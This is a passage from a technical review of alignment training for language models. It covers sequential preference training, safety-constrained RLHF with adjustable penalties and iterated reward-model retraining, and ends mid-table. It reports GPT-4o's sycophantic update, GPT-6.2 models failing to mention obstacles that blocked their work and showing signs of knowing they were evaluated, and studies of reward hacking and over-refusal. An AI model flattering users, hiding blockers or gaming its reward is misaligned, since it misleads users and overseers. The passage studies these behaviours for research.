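In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) ran sequential DPO on Llama 3.1 8B with four datasets. They chose two objectives from each dataset and trained on them in both orders. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs in which the trained model favoured the preferred answer more strongly than the original Llama did. The original model scores 50 percent by definition.

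| Dataset | Order of training | Accuracy on the earlier objective, after each stage (%) | Accuracy on the later objective, after each stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, helpful | 67.0 → 61.4 | 38.1 → 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, harmless | 66.1 → 55.4 | 41.1 → 59.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 86.1 → 80.1 | 51.2 → 59.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 66.0 → 57.0 | 45.3 → 83.9 |
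| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, helpful | 95.6 → 95.9 | 51.4 → 58.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, harmless | 67.3 → 57.4 | 73.5 → 95.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Instructions, honesty | 85.1 → 87.8 | 84.3 → 86.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instructions | 82.4 → 84.1 | 85.8 → 87.9 |

The last stage never erased what the model had learned in the earlier one. Accuracy on the earlier objective fell by 6 to 11 points in five runs and rose slightly in three. In UltraFeedback, the objectives overlap so much that training on either one also taught the model most of the other.

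Applying Plaut's formula to these accuracies gives a persistence of 0.78 for harmlessness and 0.62 for helpfulness on HH-RLHF, and about 1.0 and 0.38 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Safety again lasts better than helpfulness, although helpfulness does not disappear. Weak helpfulness training probably does not explain this difference on HH-RLHF, where each objective reached about the same accuracy when it came first. These results give Plaut's finding some support, but Plaut scored what agents did, while Bhandari and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answers, which can change without any visible change in behaviour.

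An average margin can rise even when many individual pairs get worse. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin in favour of the more helpful answer rose from 0.62 to 1.23, but accuracy fell by ten points. Some pairs' margins must have grown a great deal while many others fell below the original model's level.

Bhandari and colleagues therefore also sorted the pairs by how strongly the model favoured the preferred answer after the first stage. When harmlessness followed helpfulness on HH-RLHF, only 39 percent of the helpfulness pairs improved, and the pairs with the strongest preferences lost the most. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since pairs chosen for high scores tend to score lower the next time. But regression can't fully explain it, because in UltraFeedback about 80 percent of pairs improved and the strongest preferences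 gained the most. The strongest preferences also gained the most among harmlessness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF after helpfulness training, where 72 percent of pairs improved.

Bhandari and colleagues compared the gradients of the old and new objectives during the second stage and found average cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. They conclude that direct opposition between the gradients is probably not the main cause, and suggest unequal signals, indirect changes to the model's representations or a lack of continued practice on the old pairs.

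The measurements make strong opposition unlikely, but weak, persistent opposition could still be responsible. When steps are very small, each step changes the old loss by an amount that depends on the inner product between the update and the old gradient, and these changes add up to the total. If the old loss rose, the updates must therefore have opposed the old objective on average, at least slightly. Noise in small batches also pushes measured cosines toward zero, and each run had only five to eight measurements, all on small added matrices about 1 percent of the model's size. The most negative cosine came from the run that lost the largest share of its earlier margin, 69 percent.

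### Two objectives in one judge

In RLHF, the conflict can arise before the policy's training even begins, inside the reward model. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, starting from two families of small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. A third of them learned helpfulness, a third harmlessness and a third both. The differences are large on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests without also refusing safe ones. Tanwar and Atanasova report these average accuracies:

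| Trained for | Should refuse (%) | Should answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7 | 5.8 |
| Helpfulness | 11.5 | 91.4 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 |

The combined models do worse than each specialist on that specialist's own task, but they are much better judges overall, averaging 75 percent across the two columns, compared with about 52 percent for either specialist.

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the neurons that were most active on each objective's data. The sets for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for random sets. Switching off the shared neurons in the combined models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

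They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the combined model. A pair of copies scored +1 if both changed the model's behaviour in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. The average was −0.5 on harmlessness tasks, compared with 0.375 for random neurons, which suggests the two objectives require conflicting activity from the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks the average was only −0.04, compared with 0.09 for random neurons, so the evidence there is weak.

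The combined models' scores were also closer to zero, even when their judgments were right. A policy trained on such scores may get a weaker training signal favoring the better answer, unless the training method rescales the rewards. A developer could avoid conflict within a single reward model by using a separate one for each stage, but the policy would then have to reconcile the objectives. The problem may be smaller in practice, since Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models handle both kinds of data better.

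### Five stages in a released model

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, describe a full sequence of this kind for models that the chip company NVIDIA released publicly. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran five stages of reinforcement learning: RLHF, exact instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and repairing software. These are the scores of the 8-billion-weight model that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning:

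| After | Human preference (ArenaHard) | Exact instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Mathematics | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
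| Programming | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

Most gains lasted, and some stages also improved skills they did not target. RLHF raised the programming score by 10.5 points even though its prompts excluded competitive programming. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains to shorter, less repetitive answers.

The large exception is exact instruction following, which RLHF lowered by 20.7 points. According to Wang and colleagues, the RLHF prompts resembled the test prompts, and the reward model gave higher scores for qualities that people like but that can conflict with literal constraints.

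The next stage had the opposite problem because its reward came from a program that only checks constraints. Such a program gives full marks to a terrible summary if it is under 300 words, and in early experiments this reward damaged what the model had learned from RLHF. For the model in the table, Wang and colleagues limited the damage by training instruction following only in the mode without long reasoning. For their models that always reason, they changed the reward so that an answer that breaks a constraint gets 0, and any other answer gets 1 plus a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the RLHF reward model's score. This keeps the earlier objective in the later stage, so part of the stability comes from mixing objectives.

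Wang and colleagues give several reasons why a model trained with reinforcement learning in stages should forget little. The model learns from its own answers, so old behaviour keeps appearing in training and survives if it still earns reward. The rewards of different stages also have much in common, and the prompts mostly come from different domains. These reasons are plausible, but the stage-by-stage scores don't distinguish between them. The training used no KL penalty, so that can't be the explanation. The reported benchmarks include no test of refusals or other safety behaviour, so they don't show whether safety training would last through the later stages.

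Wang and colleagues report that swapping the order of RLHF and instruction following gave much worse results. Yet *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) starts with instruction following and leaves RLHF until later. Forgetting was still a problem, so a distillation stage between the two combines specialised skills in a single model and is meant to limit losses in performance. The best order evidently depends on the rest of the training recipe.

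### From one release to the next

Product releases that correct one behaviour also sometimes worsen another. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

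OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and launched the update anyway. The rollout finished on 25 April, and three days later the company began restoring an earlier version.

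This looks more like exploitation than a forced swing, because the model pleased the people rating it while serving them less well. OpenAI corrected it by restoring an earlier model, so training did not reverse the behaviour.

The newer case is a trade-off between two kinds of good conduct. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. The improvement may be partly an effect of testing, since GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more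 signs of knowing that it was being evaluated (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

Neither case establishes a cycle. GPT-4o returned to an earlier state only once, when engineers restored a saved version. The GPT-6.2 comparison covers only two releases, and between them one behaviour improved and another got worse. Releases can also differ in data, rewards and underlying model at once, so even if one score repeatedly rose and fell, the cause might be different each time. Finding a cycle would require running the same tests on a long series of releases and knowing what the developer changed between them.

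## A safety limit enforced by an adjustable penalty

In the methods so far, the developer decides how much each objective counts, either directly or through the order and length of the turns. The developer can instead set a limit on harm and let training find the weight. The goal is then to find the most helpful policy whose average harm stays below the limit. The adjustable penalty weight λ rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. This weight is a Lagrange multiplier, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a learned penalty for breaking the limit.

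### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this method to language models and believed they were the first to do so. Crowdworkers judged the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers separately. The helpfulness judgments trained a reward model, and the harmlessness judgments trained a cost model, which gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. Ideally no answer would ever have a positive cost, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. This gives the Lagrangian

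L(π, λ) = average reward − λ · (average cost − limit)

In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts, and the two models score the answers. The policy then takes a gradient step that raises

(reward − λ · cost)/(1 + λ)

minus a KL penalty. Dividing by 1 + λ stops a large multiplier from making the step too big. The multiplier's own update is

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ · (average cost − limit)

where α is its learning rate. If λ = 1, α = 0.04 and the cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to about 1.08. The logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to recover. From λ = 0.1, the same excess raises it only to about 0.1008, a hundredth of the earlier increase. Dai and colleagues describe the updates as alternating, yet in their printed equations each update uses the other variable's old value, which would make them simultaneous. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same scheme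 for models that handle images as well as text.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of data collection and training on Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. The share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and helpfulness rose too. The improvement can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because from the second round the team also added new prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

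The comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 is a better test of the multiplier. Training with the lowest and highest weights sacrificed one objective to the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF. This is a little puzzling, because once the multiplier settles, the policy is maximising a fixed weighted sum, and a fixed penalty of the same size should have the same best policy. The advantage may come from finding a weight between the ones tested, or from changing the weight during training.

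Dai and colleagues also plotted the multiplier over the first round. They write that it fell once the model satisfied the limit, and they mention no repeated swings.

Even a run that fully settles can leave some very harmful answers, because the limit applies to the average cost. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which is below a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even this average limit.

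### Overshoot

A linear model shows why the penalty and the policy can chase each other. Let x be how much more readily the policy complies with requests than its reference model does. Complying makes answers both more helpful and more harmful, so suppose that helpfulness and harm both equal x. The limit on harm is b, and a cost of (β/2)x² plays the part of the KL penalty. With very small gradient steps,

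dx/dt = 1 − βx − λ

dλ/dt = x − b

Both variables are at rest when x = b and λ = 1 − βb. Take b = 0.5 and β = 0.1, and start when the policy has just reached the limit and the penalty is still zero:

| Time | Compliance x (limit 0.5) | Multiplier λ (at rest 0.95) | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | Harm exceeds the limit |
| 1.5 | 1.38 | 0.86 | The penalty turns the policy around |
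| 3.1 | 0.50 | 1.76 | The penalty pushes the policy past the limit |
| 4.7 | −0.25 | 1.03 | The penalty falls and compliance recovers |
| 6.3 | 0.50 | 0.26 | Harm exceeds the limit again |
| 7.8 | 1.14 | 0.89 | The penalty turns the policy around again |

The multiplier grows while harm is above the limit, so it peaks just as harm falls back to the limit. The policy then becomes over-cautious and refuses more than the reference model did. By the time compliance recovers, most of the penalty has gone.

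The eigenvalues are −β/2 ± √(β²/4 − 1). For β below 2, the system oscillates and the swings shrink at a rate of β/2. At β = 0.1 they halve every 14 time units, or about every two cycles. At β = 1 they halve every 1.4 units, and at β = 0 they never shrink. The penalised Dirac-GAN has the same dynamics, with a gradient penalty in place of the KL penalty.

The link between β and damping is exact for a policy that chooses between two answers. Let p be the probability of the riskier answer, and let x be its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), minus its log-odds under the reference model. The gradient of the KL penalty with respect to x is βp(1 − p)x. The natural gradient, which scales steps by how much they change the probabilities, divides this by p(1 − p), so the penalty contributes −βx to the update, as in the linear model. In a large network, the curvature of the reward and cost with respect to the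 weights can also add or remove damping.

Changing the multiplier's speed doesn't make the oscillations die out sooner. If the multiplier moves k times as fast, the eigenvalues become −β/2 ± √(β²/4 − k). A faster multiplier makes violations smaller and more frequent, but the oscillations still decay at rate β/2. They disappear if k is at most β²/4, which here means slowing the multiplier 400-fold. Harm would then climb to about fifteen times the limit before coming back down.

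Measuring harm with a moving average, as Safe RLHF does, can worsen the oscillations because averaging delays the multiplier's response. In the linear model with β = 0.1, the oscillations grow if an exponential average has a time constant above about 0.1 (less than 2 percent of a cycle). With a slower multiplier, the average can be longer before the oscillations grow.

### PID control of the multiplier

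*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) credits Platt and Barr with analysing these oscillations in 1988. It also points out that the ordinary multiplier update is what engineers call integral control, since λ adds up all past violations. With this kind of control, the multiplier typically lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as in the table above.

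Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard device in engineering. Its name stands for proportional, integral and derivative:

λ = K_P · (current excess) + K_I · (sum of past excesses) + K_D · (latest rise in cost)

The procedure sets λ to zero if this comes out negative.

The **proportional term** lowers the penalty as soon as harm starts to fall, even while harm is still above the limit. In the linear model, it raises the damping from β to β + K_P. With β = 0.1 and K_P = 1, the swings halve every 1.3 time units instead of every 14.

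The **integral term** is still necessary. With only a proportional term of 1, the linear model settles at x = 1.36, far above the limit of 0.5, because the penalty lasts only while x exceeds the limit. The integral term keeps growing until the excess is gone.

The **derivative term** reacts to rising harm before the policy breaks the limit. In the linear model, it divides the policy's speed by 1 + K_D. This slows the approach to the limit but also weakens the other damping, and Stooke and colleagues warn that the term may be prone to instability. Their version acts only when harm rises, so it does not slow a policy that is becoming safer.

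They tested the controller on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, costs oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most tasks. For a four-legged robot, adding a proportional term of 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200. A derivative term also removed the initial overshoot.

Raising K_I to 0.1 without a proportional term removed the cost oscillations too, but the robot earned less reward because the multiplier kept jumping between extremes. The linear model predicts that a faster multiplier shrinks the swings in harm but not those in λ. With proportional control, the multiplier stayed fairly steady and the robot could keep learning its task.

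Stooke and colleagues also found that multiplying all rewards by ten changed the training dynamics, because λ then had to become ten times larger. Scaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient made the runs nearly identical for reward scales from 0.1 to 10. This matters for RLHF too, because the scale of a learned reward is largely arbitrary.

PID control has not solved the problem. *CSPO* (2026) notes that it leaves more settings to tune, and *LOCU* (2026) found that on a task with several limits, only a narrow range of settings tracked the limits reasonably steadily. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a more general controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still described oscillation near the limit as common.

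That paper also reviews methods that damp the multiplier by penalising large values of λ. These have convergence guarantees for the last iterate, but the penalty moves the resting point. In the linear model, adding a term of −0.1λ to the multiplier's update doubles the rate at which the swings shrink, but harm settles at 0.59 instead of 0.5. A developer would have to set a stricter limit to bring harm back to 0.5.

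### Optimistic updates for constrained RLHF

Li and colleagues start from a framework that covers most of these methods for language models. The methods differ mainly in how far the policy adapts before λ changes again. Safe RLHF takes a few gradient steps. Others train the policy almost to completion, which is expensive, or use the formula for the best possible policy at a given λ:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp[(helpfulness reward + λ · safety reward)/β]

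With the formula, only λ has to be found, so there is no second variable for it to cycle with. In the linear model, λ then converges if its step size is below 2β, though it still overshoots if the step size is above β. But the formula describes an ideal distribution over answers, and a network trained by gradient steps may not reach it.

Some methods avoid changing the policy and the penalty at the same time. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, while *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model frozen and applies the trade-off as the model generates answers.

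Li and colleagues keep the gradient steps and add optimism, the method described earlier of predicting the next gradient. They argue that standard methods may not converge in the last iterate even with a KL penalty, and support this with the bilinear game, where simultaneous steps spiral outward. But that game has no KL term and therefore no damping. With any β above zero, the linear model spirals inward if the steps are small enough, so the example does not establish their claim about RLHF.

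They also tested a small problem that does include the penalty. A policy chooses between a helpful but risky answer, with a reward of 1, and a safe one, with a reward of 0. It may give the risky answer at most 30 percent of the time. The reference policy gives it exactly 30 percent of the time and is therefore the best solution. With β = 0.05 and both step sizes at 0.6, the standard method diverged and the optimistic one converged.

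A linear approximation near the solution suggests that the steps were simply too large for simultaneous updates. When p is near 0.3, it changes by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for each unit of x. Simultaneous steps therefore converge only if they are smaller than 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24. At a step size of 0.6, the approximation gives:

| Update rule | Long-run change in distance from the solution, per round |
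|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Grows by 2.3 percent |
| Alternating | Shrinks by 1.5 percent |
| Optimistic | Shrinks by 5.8 percent |

The reported divergence fits simultaneous updates, although the framework describes alternating ones. Plain alternation would have converged here, but more slowly than the optimistic method.

In the full algorithm, each round first predicts a new policy and a new λ, using the predictions from the previous round. It then returns to the round's starting point and makes the actual updates with the new predictions. The convergence theorem covers policies that can take any distribution over answers, and it needs three assumptions:

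- Some policy meets every safety requirement with room to spare.
- All rewards are bounded.
- The reference policy gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability, p_min.

With suitable step sizes, the last iterate then satisfies

KL(π\* ‖ π_t) + ‖λ\* − λ_t‖² ≤ constant · ρᵗ⁻¹

where π\* and λ\* are the solution and ρ is below 1. The error bound therefore shrinks by a fixed percentage each round.

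For real networks, Li and colleagues prove only that training approaches a neighbourhood of the solution. The proof also assumes that small changes in the weights cause limited changes in the logarithms of the answer probabilities, and that each update is close to the exact one. The extra error approaches 2/(1 − ρ) times a term that depends on the update error and on p_min. If ρ is 0.99, the multiplier is 200. The probability of any particular long answer is also tiny, so the neighbourhood could be large. Li and colleagues write that large enough batches can make the update error as small as desired. Larger batches reduce sampling noise, but they do not help a network follow the ideal change in its answer probabilities.

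Their main experiment trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They chose large steps to destabilise the standard method. The policy's learning rate was about five times the one in Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF. The optimistic method met the safety limit with competitive rewards, while the standard method ended up less safe. The optimistic model also scored higher on both helpfulness and safety in the final evaluation. Li and colleagues show these results only in charts, without exact numbers, and the scores come from proxy models, so they don't rule out overoptimisation. The experiment is also weak evidence about Safe RLHF at its usual, much smaller step sizes.

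In this experiment, the policy used ordinary updates, and only the multiplier used the optimistic gradient 2g − g₋₁. Over training, these optimistic gradients add up to the sum of all gradients plus the latest gradient again. The method is therefore a proportional-integral controller with equal gains, acting on ln λ. Its success supports the case for damping the multiplier, which can be described as either optimism or control.

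### Switching without a multiplier

A simpler method has no multiplier. It takes a step to improve the objective when harm is within the limit plus a small tolerance, and a step to reduce harm otherwise. *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods* (Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi, 2025) traces this switching gradient method to the mathematician Naum Shor.

For convex losses with gradients no longer than G, they prove that T steps bring both the loss and the constraint to within DG/√T of their targets, where D is the starting distance from the solution. If D and G are 1, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 steps. The guarantee applies to the average of the iterates that were within the tolerance. To get a single model to deploy, a developer can also pick one of these iterates at random, which gives the same accuracy in expectation. The last iterate has no such guarantee and may be just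 outside the limit.

Upadhyay and colleagues attribute the slow convergence partly to rotation. To study it, they replace the abrupt switch with a gradual one, which follows

−[(1 − σ)∇f + σ∇g]

where f is the loss, g is the harm, and σ rises from 0 to 1 as harm crosses the limit. They prove that the Jacobian has an antisymmetric part wherever the two gradients point along different lines, and that this part grows as the switch becomes more abrupt. They propose gradual switching and optimistic steps as remedies.

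However, this cannot cause rotation near the resting point. The weighted gradients cancel there, so ∇f and ∇g lie along the same line and the antisymmetric part disappears. For convex losses, the gradual method with small steps therefore approaches the resting point without circling.

A persistent swing can still come from the size of the steps. Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, analyse the rule

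w ← w − η tanh(αw)

where η is the step size and α sets how abruptly the direction changes as w crosses zero. In their example, the method balances two opposed losses, w and −w, by giving more weight to whichever is larger. The constraints are always satisfied and play no part. But gradual switching between helpfulness and a harm limit gives the same equation if both equal x, with w = x − b.

Near zero, tanh(αw) is about αw, so each step multiplies w by roughly 1 − αη. The product αη is the gain, and it determines what happens:

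| Gain αη | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | w approaches zero from one side |
| Between 1 and 2 | w changes sign at every step while shrinking toward zero |
| Above 2 | w ends up jumping between two points, one on each side of zero |

In the last case, w cannot settle at zero because each step overshoots by more than the previous error. The swing stops growing because tanh never exceeds 1, which caps the length of a step. With η = 0.1 and α = 30, the gain is 3 and w eventually alternates between about 0.043 and −0.043. Halving the step size lowers the gain to 1.5 and the cycle disappears, whereas a cycle caused by rotation would have persisted with smaller steps. A completely abrupt switch amounts to an infinite gain, so in this example it always leaves a swing one step wide.

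Luo and colleagues recommend a gain between 0.35 and 1 for the example. Their experiments use values far outside this range, with 3,200 for a task on breast cancer data and 0.001 for predicting incomes. The thresholds may not apply to losses with other scales. Some oscillation may also be harmless, because the algorithm returns an average of its iterates.

On the breast cancer data, switching reached a lower loss than a multiplier method while satisfying the constraints about equally well. Luo and colleagues also trained a policy to balance a pole under ten sets of conditions, including the gravity of Mars and Jupiter. Giving more weight to the worst conditions reduced worst-case safety violations to 307, from 379 with an earlier switching method. The difference in reward was well within the noise. Both methods switch outright, so the test supports weighting the worst case but doesn't show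 whether switching is better than an adjustable penalty.

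## Retraining the reward model in rounds

In Safe RLHF, the penalty weight changes as the policy trains, but the models that score the answers stay fixed until the next round. A policy that trains long enough against a fixed reward model tends to exploit the model's mistakes. Iterated RLHF is the usual remedy. In each round, people compare new answers from the latest policy, developers retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and the policy trains against the new reward model.

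### Why a fixed reward model fails

The answers in a reward model's training data usually come from an earlier version of the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example that if longer answers are better throughout this data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. The policy then keeps making its answers longer, well past the point where the extra length helps.

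They measured this kind of failure with a simulated judge. A reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people, and its scores counted as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. When a policy then trained against one of the smaller models, the true reward followed

R = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). It falls back to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance, and beyond that the policy is worse than before training.

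Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. Noise in the learned scores can't explain it alone. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, only half of the apparent gain is real, but under their assumptions the true reward still rises. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy has become better at earning reward, but that reward was the wrong target.

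In these experiments, a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the true reward at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Newer reward models have the same weakness. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a policy wrote up to four replies in each conversation with a simulated patient. It exploited the same patterns in the reward model as a policy trained on single replies.

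### New judgments every week

Bai and colleagues adopted iterated RLHF because their reward models were least reliable on high-scoring answers. Among pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, the reward model's accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Very good answers are hard to tell apart, and the data contained few of them. A policy trained for high scores should produce more of these answers, so the team used its best policies to generate the next answers for people to compare.

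The weekly updates added 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks, all about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues mixed these with the older data, which included 96,000 helpfulness comparisons. Each time, they trained a new reward model and a new policy instead of continuing with the old ones. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they also gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

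A controlled test separated the effect of the new answers from the effect of having more data. One reward model learned from 44,000 comparisons of answers by the initial assistant. Another learned from about the same number, split evenly between three sources: the initial assistant, a system that generated several answers and showed the highest-scoring ones, and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained against the second reward model. This shows that the source of the answers matters, but only a third of the second model's comparisons came from the weekly policies, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of retraining in rounds. Crowdworkers' ratings of the weekly policies didn't match the reward models' predictions, so some overoptimisation remained.

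Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what repetition could achieve. Suppose the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and a and b stay the same. Each round adds (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), which gives a total of

R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Going from one round to four adds about 1.4bd, and going from four to sixteen adds the same amount again. The benefit comes from keeping the policy closer to each reward model's training data. Retraining does not remove losses due to noise, which affect a. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, and they note that the formula must fail with too many rounds.

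### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter language model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model stood in for people. The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public test bed for methods that learn from human feedback. The set-up largely follows *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which studied a single round.

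In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the judge chose the better answer in each pair. A new reward model learned from these choices, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. They compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

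| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Only the latest; all rounds together; an equal sample from each round, with the total held constant |
| Reward model | Only the latest; the average or the lowest of all models' scores; one model with averaged weights |
| Policy at the start of a round | The original base policy; the latest policy; a point between the previous round's starting and final weights |

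When each round retrained the reward model on all the data and restarted from the base policy, the gap between learned and true reward narrowed every round, though the gains became small after about three. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence with every data option.

**Preference data.** Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. But it also gave the last reward model 4,000 comparisons, while the other options gave it 1,000. Much of the advantage may come from the amount of data, since Gao and colleagues found, in a different set-up, that reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. New answers evidently help too, because using only the latest data avoided the first round's collapse with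 the same 1,000 comparisons per round. Sampling 1,000 comparisons from all rounds was only slightly better than using only the latest data.

Combining the small reward models brought no clear benefit over using the latest one. With the larger models, taking the average or the lowest score gave results close to those from keeping all the data. Both methods require every past reward model to score every answer, so they need more compute with each round.

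**Starting policy.** Returning to the base policy each round was the most robust option. A policy carried forward overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth round, although the same data option worked well when training restarted from the base policy. This result contradicts Wolf and colleagues' statement elsewhere that the final round beat the earlier ones for every method. Starting partway between the old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

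Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to lost variety. After long training, the policy gives nearly the same answers each time, so it rarely tries anything that a better reward model could reinforce. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests that overoptimization may also have contributed. Optimizing too far against the reward model in one round lowers the true reward, and a policy carried forward starts the next round with that loss. Overoptimization was likely with 6,000 steps and little KL penalty, so shorter rounds might have made carrying the policy forward much safer.

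Restarting also has drawbacks, because the policy has to relearn everything in each round and can only get as far from the base policy as one round allows. In *RLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) keep some of the progress. They run reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, collect the correct solutions from several points in the run, and discard the resulting policy. They then take the policy that started the round, fine-tune it on those solutions, and begin the next round from the result.

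Averaged over four test sets, the method solved 34.4 percent of problems per attempt, against 31.5 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 55.7 percent, against 48.3 percent. The reward came from checking answers, so there was no learned reward model to retrain. In long runs, the policy still lost the ability to solve up to 35 percent of the problems it had solved earlier. Lost variety and forgetting can therefore justify a restart even when the reward is reliable.

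### Solved, postponed or repeated?

Wolf and colleagues asked whether iterated RLHF solves overoptimisation, postpones it, or repeats it in new forms. They found that iteration reduced it. Later policies still had positive true reward at distances where the first policy had collapsed. But some overoptimisation remained after four rounds under every design they tried.

They also compared the distribution of learned scores with the distribution of true ones, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round, the mismatch grew again as the policy moved far from its starting point. Longer training might therefore still have exposed serious errors, in which case part of the improvement came only from delaying them. This measure can also miss errors. If the learned scores for three answers are −1, 0 and 1 and the true scores are 1, 0 and −1, the distributions are identical even though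 the rankings are opposite.

There is less evidence on whether exploitation recurs in new forms, because the measurements track scores and not the habits that produce them, such as long answers or stock phrases. A policy that exploited length in one round and flattery in the next could have the same score curve as one that exploited length in both.

A small example shows how a true cycle could arise. Suppose answers differ only in their length x, measured from the base policy's usual length, and their true quality is 2x − x², which is highest at x = 1. The reward model is a straight line whose slope s is the average slope of true quality over the answers in its data, so s = 2(1 − average x). In each round, the policy maximises sx minus half the squared distance from where it started that round, which moves it by s.

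| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
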